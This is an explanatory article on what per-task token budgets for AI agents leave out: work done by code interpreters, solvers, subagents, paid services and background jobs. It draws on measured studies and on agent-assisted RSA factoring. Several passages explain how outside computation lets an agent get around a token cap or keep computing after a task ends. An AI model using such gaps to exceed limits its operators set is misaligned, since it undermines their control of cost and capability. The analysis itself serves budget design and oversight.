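# Computation outside the metered model: how tools, code execution and subagents affect per-task budgets

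## What does a budget on a language model count, and what does it leave out?

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word; 500 tokens make about 400 English words. Processing each token takes some arithmetic, which uses chip time and electricity that the model's operator pays for. A limit on tokens is therefore a convenient way to limit how much the model computes. A per-task budget is a token limit for a single assignment, such as fixing a bug or writing a report.

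For a model that only answers questions, the token count is a fair measure of the work, because the model does all of it. But many models now run as agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop, where it can call other programs, read what they return and choose the next step. These programs, called tools, do work of their own. The metered model is the one whose tokens or arithmetic the budget counts. Outside computation is any work that helps with the task but happens outside the metered model.

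### One task, step by step

In an example from *Task budgets*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, a developer gives Claude 100,000 tokens to audit a software project for security problems. Claude has one tool, a shell, a program that runs typed commands.

The developer's application sends the instruction, which is about 20 tokens long. Claude reasons in text about where to begin and then writes a tool call, a short request in a fixed format that names the tool and gives the command to run. The command prints the project's list of software packages and then runs `npm audit`, a standard utility that checks those packages for known vulnerabilities. Claude stops generating after writing the call, and the reasoning and the call together come to 5,000 tokens.

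Nothing has run yet, and the model cannot run anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other software acts on. Here, the developer's application reads the request and runs the command on the developer's own machine. `npm audit` then sends a description of the packages to a registry server, which looks up the vulnerabilities. The application adds the output to the conversation as 2,800 tokens of ordinary text and sends the whole conversation back to the model.

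Claude reads the new text, generates another 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a second tool call, and stops again. This call searches the source files for `eval(`, a function that executes text as code, and returns 1,200 tokens. Claude then writes a 6,000-token report with no further tool call, and the loop ends.

| Request | Tool output read | Tokens the model wrote | Counted | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
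| 1 | none | 5,000 | 5,000 | about 95,000 |
| 2 | 2,800 | 4,000 | 6,800 | about 88,200 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 6,000 | 7,200 | about 81,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 15,000 | 19,000 | |

The audit program reduces the budget only by the 2,800 tokens it printed. The reduction would be the same whether the program kept a processor busy for a second or an hour, as long as it printed the same text. A program that runs all night and prints one word uses almost none of the budget.

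The budget is also advisory. Anthropic's servers insert a countdown into the conversation, which the model uses to pace its work and finish in time, but the model may exceed the budget if stopping midway would do more harm than finishing. A separate setting, `max_tokens`, does cut the model off, but it applies to each request separately and counts only what the model generates. Neither control limits the program on the developer's machine.

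### Tokens and FLOPs

Even within the metered model, "tokens used" has more than one meaning. The application in the example resends the full conversation with every request, so the model receives its own first message twice more as input. Anthropic's task budget counts each piece of text once, for a total of 19,000 tokens. Adding up all input and output over the three requests gives roughly 36,000. The difference grows with the length of the loop, and it matters for the bill. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Longju Bai, Zhemin Huang et al., 2026) found that input made up most of the cost of programming agents. Much of that input was the same context sent repeatedly, and it dominated the cost even though providers store and reuse part of the processing.

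The other common unit is the FLOP, one floating-point arithmetic operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the usual conversion. A model consists largely of stored numbers, its parameters or weights, and many models use only some of them for any one token. Each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so

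FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × active parameters.

Epoch AI estimates that a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 200 billion FLOPs per token. If a model of that size did the security audit, the 19,000 tokens would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, excluding attention and any reprocessing of old text. Attention, the step in which the model relates the current token to the earlier ones, adds computation that grows with the length of the text before that token.

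Counting FLOPs instead of tokens accounts for the fact that a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one. But when the model runs a program such as `npm audit`, a FLOP count of the metered model includes the arithmetic of reading the program's output and, like a token count, omits the program's own operations.

### How work leaves the count

A budget on a language model can leave out work done by code, search engines, databases, solvers, other models, copies of the agent, and jobs that continue after the task ends.

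Code is the most general of these routes. A code interpreter is a tool that runs programs the model writes, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with set limits. The sandbox in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* is a Linux container with one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet connection. Anthropic charges for it by running time, which it tracks separately from tokens. A sample usage record in the documentation lists 105 input tokens, 239 output tokens and one code-execution request, but not how long the code ran.

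A search engine or a database does its work on somebody else's servers and returns a page of results. In the plain tool loop, the model has to read that page, and the budget counts that reading. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* removes much of the reading by having the model write one script that makes the tool calls and receives the intermediate results. Anthropic's example is a check of 20 employees' expenses against their limits. With direct calls, the check takes 20 rounds through the model, which receives thousands of expense items. With a script, the model receives only a few lines naming the employees who overspent. The token count falls by a large amount, although the database still answers the same 20 queries.

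Solvers are programs that take a precisely stated problem, such as a timetable with its constraints, and search for an answer that satisfies it. The model states the problem, and the solver does the search, which can be far longer than the statement. The answer may fit on one line. Anthropic's sandbox comes with general mathematical libraries, including SciPy and SymPy, that contain such routines.

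Handing work to another model is different because that work also uses tokens, which can be counted exactly even when they fall outside the first model's budget. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, for example, lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one while carrying out a task. In the documentation's sample record, the cheaper model writes 531 tokens and the advisor writes 1,612, about three times as many. The record lists the advisor's tokens on a separate line, and Anthropic bills them at the advisor's own rate, but they don't count toward the cheaper model's task budget.

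An agent can also start a subagent, another model instance that takes over part of the task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a subagent works with its own context (the text a model has before it) and returns only a summary. In a simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files, on top of nearly 3,800 tokens of instructions and setup, and returns 420 tokens to the main agent. Claude Code does not support task budgets, but anyone who counted only the main conversation would miss almost all of the subagent's work. The subagent's requests do count toward the customer's overall usage limit, as the main agent's do.

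Finally, a budget leaves out computation that continues after the task ends. An agent with a shell on a customer's machine can start a long computation in the background, report that it has started, and finish the task while the computation is still running. A later task can also draw on computation that its own budget never covered, because a customer can reopen one of Anthropic's sandboxes for up to 30 days with the files from earlier work still in it. The boundary between tasks is partly a convention. Under Anthropic's rules, a new user message, even one that reads only "Continue.", opens a fresh budget, although the countdown currently still includes earlier text that remains in the conversation.

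### Why anyone sets a limit

People set per-task limits to hold down cost, to make it predictable, and to bound what a system can do. The first two matter because agents use many tokens and their use is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. The agents used more than 1,000 times as many tokens as models that answered single coding questions or chatted about code. The run that used the most tokens on a problem typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. When the models forecast their own use, the forecasts were too low and correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best). *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a smaller spread of 1.34 times between reruns of an identical task description, and a single trial run costing eleven cents typically predicted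 spending on the same task under other descriptions and settings to within 36%. Cost is therefore easier to predict once somebody has measured the task, but a limit still protects against an unusually expensive run. The evidence that a limit also bounds ability comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On its cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. On software engineering tasks, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%. AISI caps some of its own tests at 2.5 million tokens and notes that this artificially lowers success rates. But a token cap limits these agents only as far as success depends on the metered model's own tokens. An agent that can get the same result from a solver or a second model can get around the cap, so outside computation matters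 more to somebody bounding ability than to somebody controlling spending.

### Which unit, and whose work

Most discussions of budgets mix together the unit and the scope. The unit may be tokens, FLOPs, seconds of running time or money. The scope is whose work the budget includes, which may be the metered model alone or also its subagents, the programs it starts and the servers those programs contact. Either can change without the other. Converting the security audit from tokens to FLOPs changed the unit, but the budget still left out `npm audit`. Adding a subagent's tokens to the main agent's total widens the scope without changing the unit.

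Docker's page *Budget* describes limits for agents that run on the software company's platform. A user can limit money, tokens, working time or any combination of these, and the run stops when it crosses a limit. A run-wide budget counts usage by every agent in the run, while a named budget counts only usage by the agents assigned to it. These limits are enforced, unlike Anthropic's countdown, but a dollar limit covers more work outside the model than a token limit only if some of that work has a price.

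*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on cybersecurity work, shows how a budget in dollars depends on which spending it includes. It plots the scores of agents that investigate attacks against their spending, using two sets of curves. One set counts only the cost of the model's tokens, while the other adds the agents' paid calls to a web search service and to a service that looks up internet domains. The runs and scores are the same in both. A tool with no price adds nothing to either set. Some omissions of this kind are surely reasonable, since hardly anyone would count the computing that a search company had already done to build its index toward a single task's budget.

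## How much computation can a few tokens of code start?

A few tokens of code can start as much computation as the computer can do before somebody stops it. The Python line `for i in range(10000000): check(i)` tests ten million numbers. Three more zeros raise that to ten billion and add only about one token. If the model writes a condition instead of a number, such as "continue until a test fails", the program's length no longer depends on how long it runs.

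When a model works by writing text itself rather than by running code, a token limit does bound its computation. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that do a limited amount of arithmetic for each token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) measures how much computation a given number of reasoning tokens can cover by comparing transformers with Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer that read and write symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. For an input of n tokens, a slightly idealised transformer that writes t tokens of reasoning can imitate t steps of any Turing machine. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce whatever the transformer does in roughly t² + n² steps. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with unlimited tokens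 can imitate any Turing machine to the end, but the number of tokens it needs grows with the number of steps.

For programs, no formula can turn a limit on length into a limit on running time. A Turing machine with five states and two symbols is a table of ten rules. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that, among all such machines that start on an empty tape and eventually stop, the one that runs longest takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, and so twelve rules, the current record is more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers of two whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos, and no physical computer could count to it. No algorithm can calculate the maximum running time, or even an upper bound on it, from the number of states. Such an algorithm would also settle whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing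 proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has a standard model that doesn't count outside work, called an oracle machine. This is a Turing machine with an extra tape for questions. It writes a question on that tape, enters a special state, and has the answer one step later. In the definition in *Computational Complexity*, a University of Amsterdam course handout, the question is always whether the string on the tape belongs to some fixed set, and the query counts as a single step whatever the set is, even if it is the set of all programs that eventually stop. Theorists leave out the oracle's work on purpose, to find out what else would become easy if one hard problem could be solved in a single step. A token budget leaves out a code interpreter's work in much the same way, although a real interpreter needs time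 and electricity.

### Two theorems about tools

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, proved two theorems comparing a model that only writes text with the same model plus a Python interpreter. The first concerns what a model can produce. Lin and Xu define a model's support as the set of texts it generates with non-zero probability for a given prompt. Most models give every token at least a tiny probability, so this set contains nearly every text. The theorem therefore uses the empirical support, which keeps only texts whose probability is at least some threshold ε.

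Their proof relies on a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and repeats that string whenever the same input comes back. Suppose that a correct solution y\* to a problem x has to contain the oracle's output. The model with the tool calls the oracle and copies the result. The text-only model has to guess among 2^m equally likely strings, so

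probability of y\* without the tool = 2^(−m) × probability of y\* with the tool.

For m = 256, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. With a threshold ε between the two probabilities, y\* is inside the empirical support of the model with the tool but outside that of the text-only model. The model with the tool can still write any text-only solution by not calling the tool.

That last step holds for the plain support, but a model that sometimes calls its tool gives text-only solutions less probability than before, and some of them could drop below ε. The random oracle is also an idealisation. Real functions that resemble it, such as the hash function SHA-256, are published sequences of bit operations, which a model could in principle work through in writing instead of guessing. The theorem also has little to do with the amount of outside work, since a computer evaluates SHA-256 on a short input in about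 a microsecond.

The second theorem is about token budgets. Lin and Xu count all of a solution's tokens towards the budget, including the prompt, the model's own text and everything that passes to and from the tool. They treat two solutions as the same strategy if both carry out the same core algorithm. A strategy belongs to a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one version of it within that budget. The theorem is that, for large enough problems, the feasible support of the text-only model is strictly smaller than that of the model with the tool.

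The proof compares how token counts grow for text and for code. To carry out a loop over n numbers in text, a model has to write "first, for n = 1", then "next, for n = 2", and so on, which takes at least n tokens. A program for the same loop takes a few dozen tokens for any n. Once n exceeds the budget B, the text no longer fits, but the program still does. Lin and Xu give the same argument for searching a network, where the text grows with the number of nodes and links, and for solving n equations in n unknowns, where they estimate that a full narration takes about n³ tokens.

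### How far the second theorem holds

The theorem as printed has its quantifiers in the wrong order: "there exists a problem size n_B such that for any token budget B". Read literally, it means that a single problem size is too large for every budget. That is false, because a budget of a billion tokens easily covers a loop over a thousand numbers. The proof and the subscript in n_B show that Lin and Xu meant that for every budget B there is a problem size n_B.

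A model that writes a program uses a constant number of tokens only if the program reads the data from a file, fetches them itself or generates them from a rule. A system of 1,000 equations has a million coefficients, and if they are in the prompt, both models have to process them. The answer also has to be short, and a limit on the size of replies would restrict how much the program can return.

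More importantly, a model that can't carry out one strategy may still reach the answer by another. A text-only model can't add up the numbers from 1 to a billion one by one, but it can get the sum in one line with the formula n(n + 1)/2. Under Lin and Xu's definition, this is a different strategy, so the example doesn't contradict their theorem. Proving that an answer is out of reach requires ruling out every possible line of reasoning. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) does this for several algorithmic problems, but the proven minimums are only about N or N log N tokens for an input of length N. Much larger minimums would imply new minimum running times for Turing machines, which mathematicians have found extremely hard to prove. The figure of n³ tokens for linear systems is therefore the length of one method written out, and a shorter one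 may exist.

In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) used a simplified model of transformers that limits how much information can flow into each new token. They proved that, in this model, three tasks need reasoning whose length grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. The tasks include deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros and whether a path connects two points in a network. In their experiments on these tasks, the length of GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly linearly with input length, and performance fell substantially when the token allowance was too small.

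They also give a more general argument. Suppose that every algorithm for some problem needs at least t(n) steps, and that a transformer needs about n² steps to produce one token. Then the transformer needs at least about t(n)/n² tokens of reasoning to solve the problem, since otherwise running it would be a faster algorithm. The time hierarchy theorem guarantees that such problems exist with t(n) as large as one likes. For those problems the corrected theorem holds for answers as well as strategies, because a fixed program can solve instances whose shortest reasoning exceeds any given budget.

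Lin and Xu count the tool's input and output against the budget B, but not its running time. The advantage they prove depends on this choice. If each pass through a loop used up a unit of B, a loop over n numbers would use at least n units with or without the interpreter, and the proof would fail.

Not every tool lets a few tokens start a long computation. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a single fixed-precision transformer cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with written reasoning. When they added a memory and simple tools and ran the system in a loop, the resulting agent could compute anything a Turing machine can. But each of those tools finishes in time proportional to the length of its input, so a long computation on a short input takes many calls. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power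 of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) reports a related result for recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size internal state from one token to the next. Tools with finite memory add almost nothing to what these networks can compute, while one tool with an unlimited tape lets them compute anything computable. Outside memory can thus extend what an agent can compute, but the amount of computation becomes largely independent of the token count when a tool can loop by itself, as a code interpreter can.

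### What the interpreter added in experiments

Lin and Xu tested their claims on competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train it to solve 10,000 problems with a Python interpreter. They then compared it with plain Qwen3-8B, which wrote only text. Both could write up to 16,384 tokens per response. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For large k, this approximates what a model can solve at all, rather than what it solves reliably.

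| Benchmark | Text only, 1 attempt | With Python, 1 attempt | Text only, 256 attempts | With Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

AIME is an American school competition with 30 problems a year, so the differences at 256 attempts amount to two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. Omni-MATH-512 gives stronger evidence because it has 512 problems, all very hard. The model with Python solved 15.4% of these that plain Qwen3-8B never did, and failed on 1.8% that plain Qwen3-8B solved, for a net gain of 70 problems.

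Some of that gain may come from the training, since only one of the two models had it. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training in a different setting by giving a model the same search tool before and after training. On 100 questions that needed two searches in sequence, the trained model gained five that the untrained model had missed in 64 attempts and lost one. On 100 mathematics problems without a tool, it gained three and lost three, so changes of a few problems may well be chance. If training had a similarly small effect for Lin and Xu, most of the 14-point gain on Omni-MATH-512 would be due to the interpreter, but they did not run the comparison needed to confirm this.

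The absolute scores are out of date. Two newer open models reach 99.2% on AIME 2025 with tools, according to *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026).

In one of Lin and Xu's transcripts, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers (m, n), both up to 100, for which a certain kind of polygon fits inside a circle. The model derived an equation in text, then wrote a program of fewer than 30 lines that checked all 10,000 pairs and printed a single number, 940. Checking the pairs in text would have used up the token allowance many times over, while the computer needed only a small fraction of a second.

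### A linear system in FLOPs

How the code's computation compares with the model's depends on the size of the problem. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* lists code blocks of 137 and 325 tokens for its two models, so 200 tokens is a realistic length for a program and its reply. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, a model with 8 billion parameters uses 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, or 3.2 × 10¹² for 200 tokens.

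Suppose the program solves n linear equations in n unknowns, with coefficients from a file, and prints one number from the solution. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, subtracts multiples of the first equation from all the others to remove the first unknown. That takes about n multiplications and n subtractions for each of roughly n equations, or about 2n² operations. Removing the second unknown takes about 2(n − 1)² operations, and so on, for a total of about (2/3)n³.

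| Unknowns (n) | FLOPs for the solution | Equivalent in model tokens | Memory for the coefficients | Time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7 × 10⁸ | 0.04 | 8 MB | about 0.01 seconds |
| 20,000 | 5.3 × 10¹² | about 330 | 3.2 GB | just under 2 minutes |
| 100,000 | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ | about 42,000 | 80 GB | 3.7 hours |

The times assume 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per second, a plausible rate for one modern core running well-optimised code. At n = 1,000 the program does less arithmetic than the model does for a single token. At n = 20,000 it does more than the model does for all 200 tokens, and at n = 100,000 it does about 200 times as much. The program also overtakes a larger model, but at a larger n. With 100 billion active parameters, the 200 tokens take 4 × 10¹³ FLOPs, and the program exceeds that at about n = 39,000.

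Systems of 100,000 dense equations are rare, and typical calls are much more like the polygon count. Most tool calls therefore probably use far fewer FLOPs than the model that makes them, though only measurements of real agents can confirm that. But a call's token count doesn't limit how much computation it can start. Memory limits rule out some cases, since the large system's 80 GB of coefficients would not fit into Anthropic's 5 GiB sandbox. They don't rule out repeated computation, because a program that solves a small system a million times needs no more memory than one that solves it once.

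An exact program can also use far less computation than a model working in text. If a model carried out the elimination at one operation per token, which is a generous assumption, each operation would take 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs instead of one. For 1,000 unknowns, the total would be about 10¹⁹ FLOPs, compared with less than 10⁹ for the program.

A model working in text would probably also make mistakes. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on puzzles that involve rearranging a row of items by swapping neighbours. An exact search program solves these in under a tenth of a second. On puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps, the models were right 17% to 42% of the time in text and 76% to 94% of the time when they could call the search program. Prompts that encouraged longer reasoning added only about one percentage point. When models had the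 program, their remaining failures came from formatting and copying errors between model and tool. Newer models may do better in text, but the program would still need very little computation, since a tenth of a second on a 3 GHz core is 300 million clock cycles.

### What a time limit changes

With a time limit on each program, the token budget does put a ceiling on outside work. Suppose that the sandbox stops every program after T seconds and that its hardware does S operations per second. If each call takes at least c tokens to write and read, a budget of B tokens allows at most B/c calls, and together they can do at most

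(B/c) × S × T operations.

With a limit of one minute on the core assumed above, one call can do 3 × 10¹² operations, nearly as many as the 8-billion-parameter model does for 200 tokens. The security audit's budget of 100,000 tokens then allows 500 calls of 200 tokens each. Together, they could run the core for more than eight hours and do about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations. The model's own tokens take 1.6 × 10¹⁵, so in this setting the interpreter can at most roughly double the total.

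The ceiling holds only if the hardware limit is enforced. A modern data-centre GPU, a chip built for parallel arithmetic, does around 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so access to one would raise the ceiling by a factor of 20,000. The sandbox must also stop any background processes the program has started, and a time limit on the sandbox does not cover work on other people's servers, such as the registry that `npm audit` contacts.

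A time limit also does little to restrict efficient programs. The puzzle search can run 600 times in one minute, and a limit short enough to stop it would stop most ordinary tools too.

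## How much computing do agents' tools do in practice, and what does it add?

In ordinary programming work, an agent's tools account for a sizeable part of the time but very little of the arithmetic. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on 111 real software problems. The runs used either Claude Haiku 4.5, on Anthropic's servers, or GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, on a local graphics chip. Each run had its own container on a 24-core machine, with no resource limits. The researchers sampled processor and memory use every second and timed each tool call from the model's request to the returned result.

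An average run took 5.8 minutes with Haiku and 10.8 with GLM. Model reasoning accounted for 40–45% of that time, tools for 13–24%, and starting the container and the agent for the remaining 31–48%. The start-up share mostly reflects this particular set-up. The container software had to adjust file ownership throughout disk images of 3 to 17 GB, and an operator who keeps containers ready in advance would avoid most of that. Excluding start-up, tools took an average of 20% of the time with Haiku and 35% with GLM, ranging from 0 to 86% in individual runs.

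Running the software's own tests took up 73% of the time in shell commands with Haiku and 44% with GLM. In 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and one GLM run did so 56 times. Each repeat uses few tokens, but the computer has to run the tests again in full.

### How the time divides on other tasks

In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of agent work on seven benchmarks, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model. They ran each benchmark once and recorded what the model wrote and how long it took. In later experiments, they replayed those recordings while the tools ran for real, which kept the model's randomness out of the comparison.

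For questions about a local collection of Wikipedia passages, the agent needed two or three rounds, and searching the collection took 62% of the time. Web research took 6 to 14 rounds. The agent waited for outside web services for about half of that time, while the tools that summarised the results on the researchers' own machine took only 10.5%. On programming tasks, tools running on that machine took 39% of the time.

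*AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) instead varied the framework, the software that runs the loop between model and tools. It tested ten frameworks on the same 11 programming problems, all with a DeepSeek model.

| Measurement | Local tools | Waiting for the model | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, programming | 13–24% | 40–45% | 31–48%, start-up |
| Hong, programming, ten frameworks | 22–43% | 47–78% | a small share, planning |
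| Choi and colleagues, programming | 39% | about 61% | |
| Choi and colleagues, questions on local documents | 62% | about 38% | |
| Choi and colleagues, web research | 10.5% | about 40% | 49%, web services |

The three programming results agree fairly well if start-up is excluded, with tools taking somewhere between a fifth and two fifths of the time. But that share depends on the model's speed as much as on the tools. If the model in Choi and colleagues' programming runs had answered twice as fast, the tools' share would have risen from 39% to 56% even though the tools did the same amount of computing. Waiting time also includes queues and network delays. The 49% for web services measures only how long the agent waited, which doesn't show whether a search company used thousands of processors for a fraction of a second or one processor for the whole wait.

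### Processor work, memory and energy

Zheng and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison of the arithmetic done by a typical agent's tools and by its model. Average processor use was 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. Multiplying by the average running times gives about 46 core-seconds per task for Haiku and 49 for GLM. At 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per second, the rate assumed earlier for one core running well-optimised code, 49 core-seconds could deliver at most 2.5 × 10¹² FLOPs. A model with 100 billion active parameters does that much arithmetic for about 12 tokens, and one with 8 billion for about 150.

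The true figure is probably even lower, because test suites mostly compare, copy and branch rather than do dense arithmetic, and because the processor figures include the agent software itself. However, those figures exclude work on remote servers. Even so, a model of the larger size would use more than a thousand times as many FLOPs on the 19,000-token security audit as these tools could have done. A FLOP count that excludes local tools is therefore almost complete for everyday programming.

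Memory, rather than CPU, limits how many agents fit on one machine. The agent software used a steady 185 MB or so, but tool calls raised this to 2–4 GB for a second or two at a time. With Haiku, 98.5% of the sharp rises in memory use happened during tool calls. In the most extreme run, on a library for medical images, peak memory use was 15.4 times the average. If each agent reserves its peak, 128 GB is enough for 32 to 64 agents, and even 64 would use only about a third of the 24 cores' capacity.

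*A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj et al., 2025) measured the energy used by agents whose model and tools ran on the researchers' own hardware. General-purpose processors used up to 44% of the dynamic energy, the part a chip draws beyond its idle consumption. This maximum, reached when the system handled many requests at once, is far above the tools' likely share of the arithmetic, partly because a general-purpose processor uses much more energy per operation than a graphics chip does on the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's work.

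The share of an agent's computing that happens outside the model depends on the measure. The same tools can account for a third of the time, nearly all the memory on the machine they run on and up to two fifths of the energy, but well under a thousandth of the FLOPs.

In *PeakBench*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) profiled a much wider range of tools, about 1,200, from financial data services to image editors. They gave each tool one or more labels for the resources it strains.

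| Label | Number of tools |
|---|---|
| Memory-heavy | 632 |
| Network-heavy | 417 |
| Processor-heavy | 201 |
| Disk-heavy | 64 |
| Starts many processes | 7 |
| Lightweight | 436 |

Memory-heavy tools outnumber processor-heavy ones by three to one, which fits what Zheng and colleagues found for programming. These are counts of tools in a catalogue, though, and don't measure how often agents call each one. Chen and colleagues also divide a tool's consumption into a fixed part, which it needs to stay ready, and a variable part, which depends on the input. For example, a tool with its own neural network keeps the network's weights in memory even when no agent is calling it.

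No single measurement is a good substitute for the others. Across Hong's frameworks, the rank correlation was 0.54 between processor time and peak memory and 0.13 between peak memory and the number of processes started, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The number of tool calls is also a poor guide to computing use. On identical problems, a call launched an average of 117 programs in the framework MetaGPT and three in the framework CAMEL. The choice of framework explained 53% of the variation in peak memory, and the choice of problem only 4%.

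The closest measure to a token count in these data is the number of rounds between model and tools. Zheng and colleagues found that it correlated moderately to strongly with running time (0.57 to 0.82) but hardly at all with peak memory (below 0.11). Runs with more rounds usually take longer, but the number of rounds is a poor predictor of whether a command will need 300 MB or 4 GB. A previous run is also a poor guide to running time. Three attempts at one problem took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions.

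### Agents that direct large computations

Averages from five-minute programming tasks are a poor guide to how much computing an agent uses when it has access to a data centre. In September 2026, engineers working with AI agents twice broke the public record for factoring an RSA number. RSA numbers, published in 1991 as a challenge, are each the product of two large secret primes. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering such primes.

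Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit number RSA-260 on 3 September. kjfriedo's Slovak summary of Lu's technical report, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, gives the computing time for each stage of the method, the number field sieve. First, finding a pair of polynomials suited to the number took 643 GPU-days. Then, searching for billions of numerical relations took 3,813 GPU-days. Finally, combining the relations by solving a system of linear equations with 656 million rows took 467 GPU-days. The total is about 4,900 GPU-days, or 118,000 GPU-hours, at an estimated cost of $414,000. The main computation took about two weeks because many GPUs worked in parallel.

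Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor the 896-bit *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) on 19 September. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the computation at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 263,000 GPU-hours. Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on GPUs and managed the jobs, which ran at low priority whenever regular work left machines free. The computation used at most 2,048 GPUs, according to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026). If all of them had run for the full ten days, the total would have been 56 GPU-years, so on average a little over half were in use.

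These accounts do not give the agents' token counts, but GPU time allows a rough comparison between this computing and the agents' own. Suppose a GPU with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second runs a model with 100 billion active parameters at a fifth of that rate. It then processes about 1,000 tokens a second. In the 118,000 GPU-hours that RSA-260 took, such GPUs could process about 420 billion tokens, or about 100 billion at a twentieth of the peak rate. For scale, Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of agents working through a command line, lists 21.6 billion tokens for Claude Sonnet 5's entire leaderboard run and 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5's. Unless Lu's agents used several times more tokens than a model uses on a whole benchmark, most of the computing was outside the model.

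The case also suggests that tokens and outside computation don't simply add up. Lu's agents, which run under the name Devin, spent some of their tokens making the factoring software faster. By Lu's estimate, the search for relations took about a tenth of the computation that the best publicly known software would have needed. With a tighter token budget, the agents might have done less of that work and needed a much larger computation. Lu and Weis also supervised their projects, each of which ran for days, so neither is an example of an agent taking over a data centre by itself after one instruction.

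Machine time is an unreliable measure of computation here as well. The previous record, RSA-250, took about 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors, according to Schneier on Security's *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). Emmanuel Thomé, one of the researchers behind that record, expected RSA-260 to need about three times as much computation, as reported by Hall in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. That would be some 8,000 core-years, but Lu's run took 13.5 GPU-years. New chips and faster software together reduced the machine-years needed by a factor of about 600, with no change in the basic algorithm.

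AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in a white paper in May 2025, is designed to do a lot of computation outside the language model. The model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the changed program, and the best-scoring versions become the starting point for further proposals. The white paper describes spending on the order of 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate as feasible. On one ordinary core, at the rate assumed above, 100 hours is 1.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A model with 100 billion active parameters that read and wrote 10,000 tokens to produce the candidate would use 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about a ninth as much. If the evaluation ran on accelerator chips, which AlphaEvolve can also use, the difference would be far larger.

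AlphaEvolve can try candidates on easy tests first and drop the weak ones, so not every candidate gets a full evaluation. The surrounding software evaluates each proposal without a tool call from the model, so a limit on the model's tool calls would not restrict these evaluations.

These cases differ from the programming runs mainly in their hardware. A single core takes about eight hours to do the arithmetic that the 100-billion-parameter model does in roughly 7,200 tokens. An agent with only a few cores will therefore rarely do more arithmetic outside the model than inside it, whatever programs it writes, while an agent with thousands of GPUs easily can.

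### Moving work from the model into a script

How much computing an agent's tools do is a separate question from how much they help. The fairest way to measure how much they help is to keep the model the same and change only what it can run.

Anthropic has published such comparisons for programmatic tool calling, which lets Claude call tools from a script and read only what the script prints. On a test in which an agent manages projects with 75 tools available, the feature reduced billed input tokens by about 38% with no change in accuracy. In ordinary customer traffic, requests that offer between 10 and 49 tools typically use 20–40% fewer tokens with it. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. The agent in that test makes one or two calls per turn and has to think about each result before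 choosing the next step, so a script can't skip any of the model's rounds, and writing it and starting the container only add overhead.

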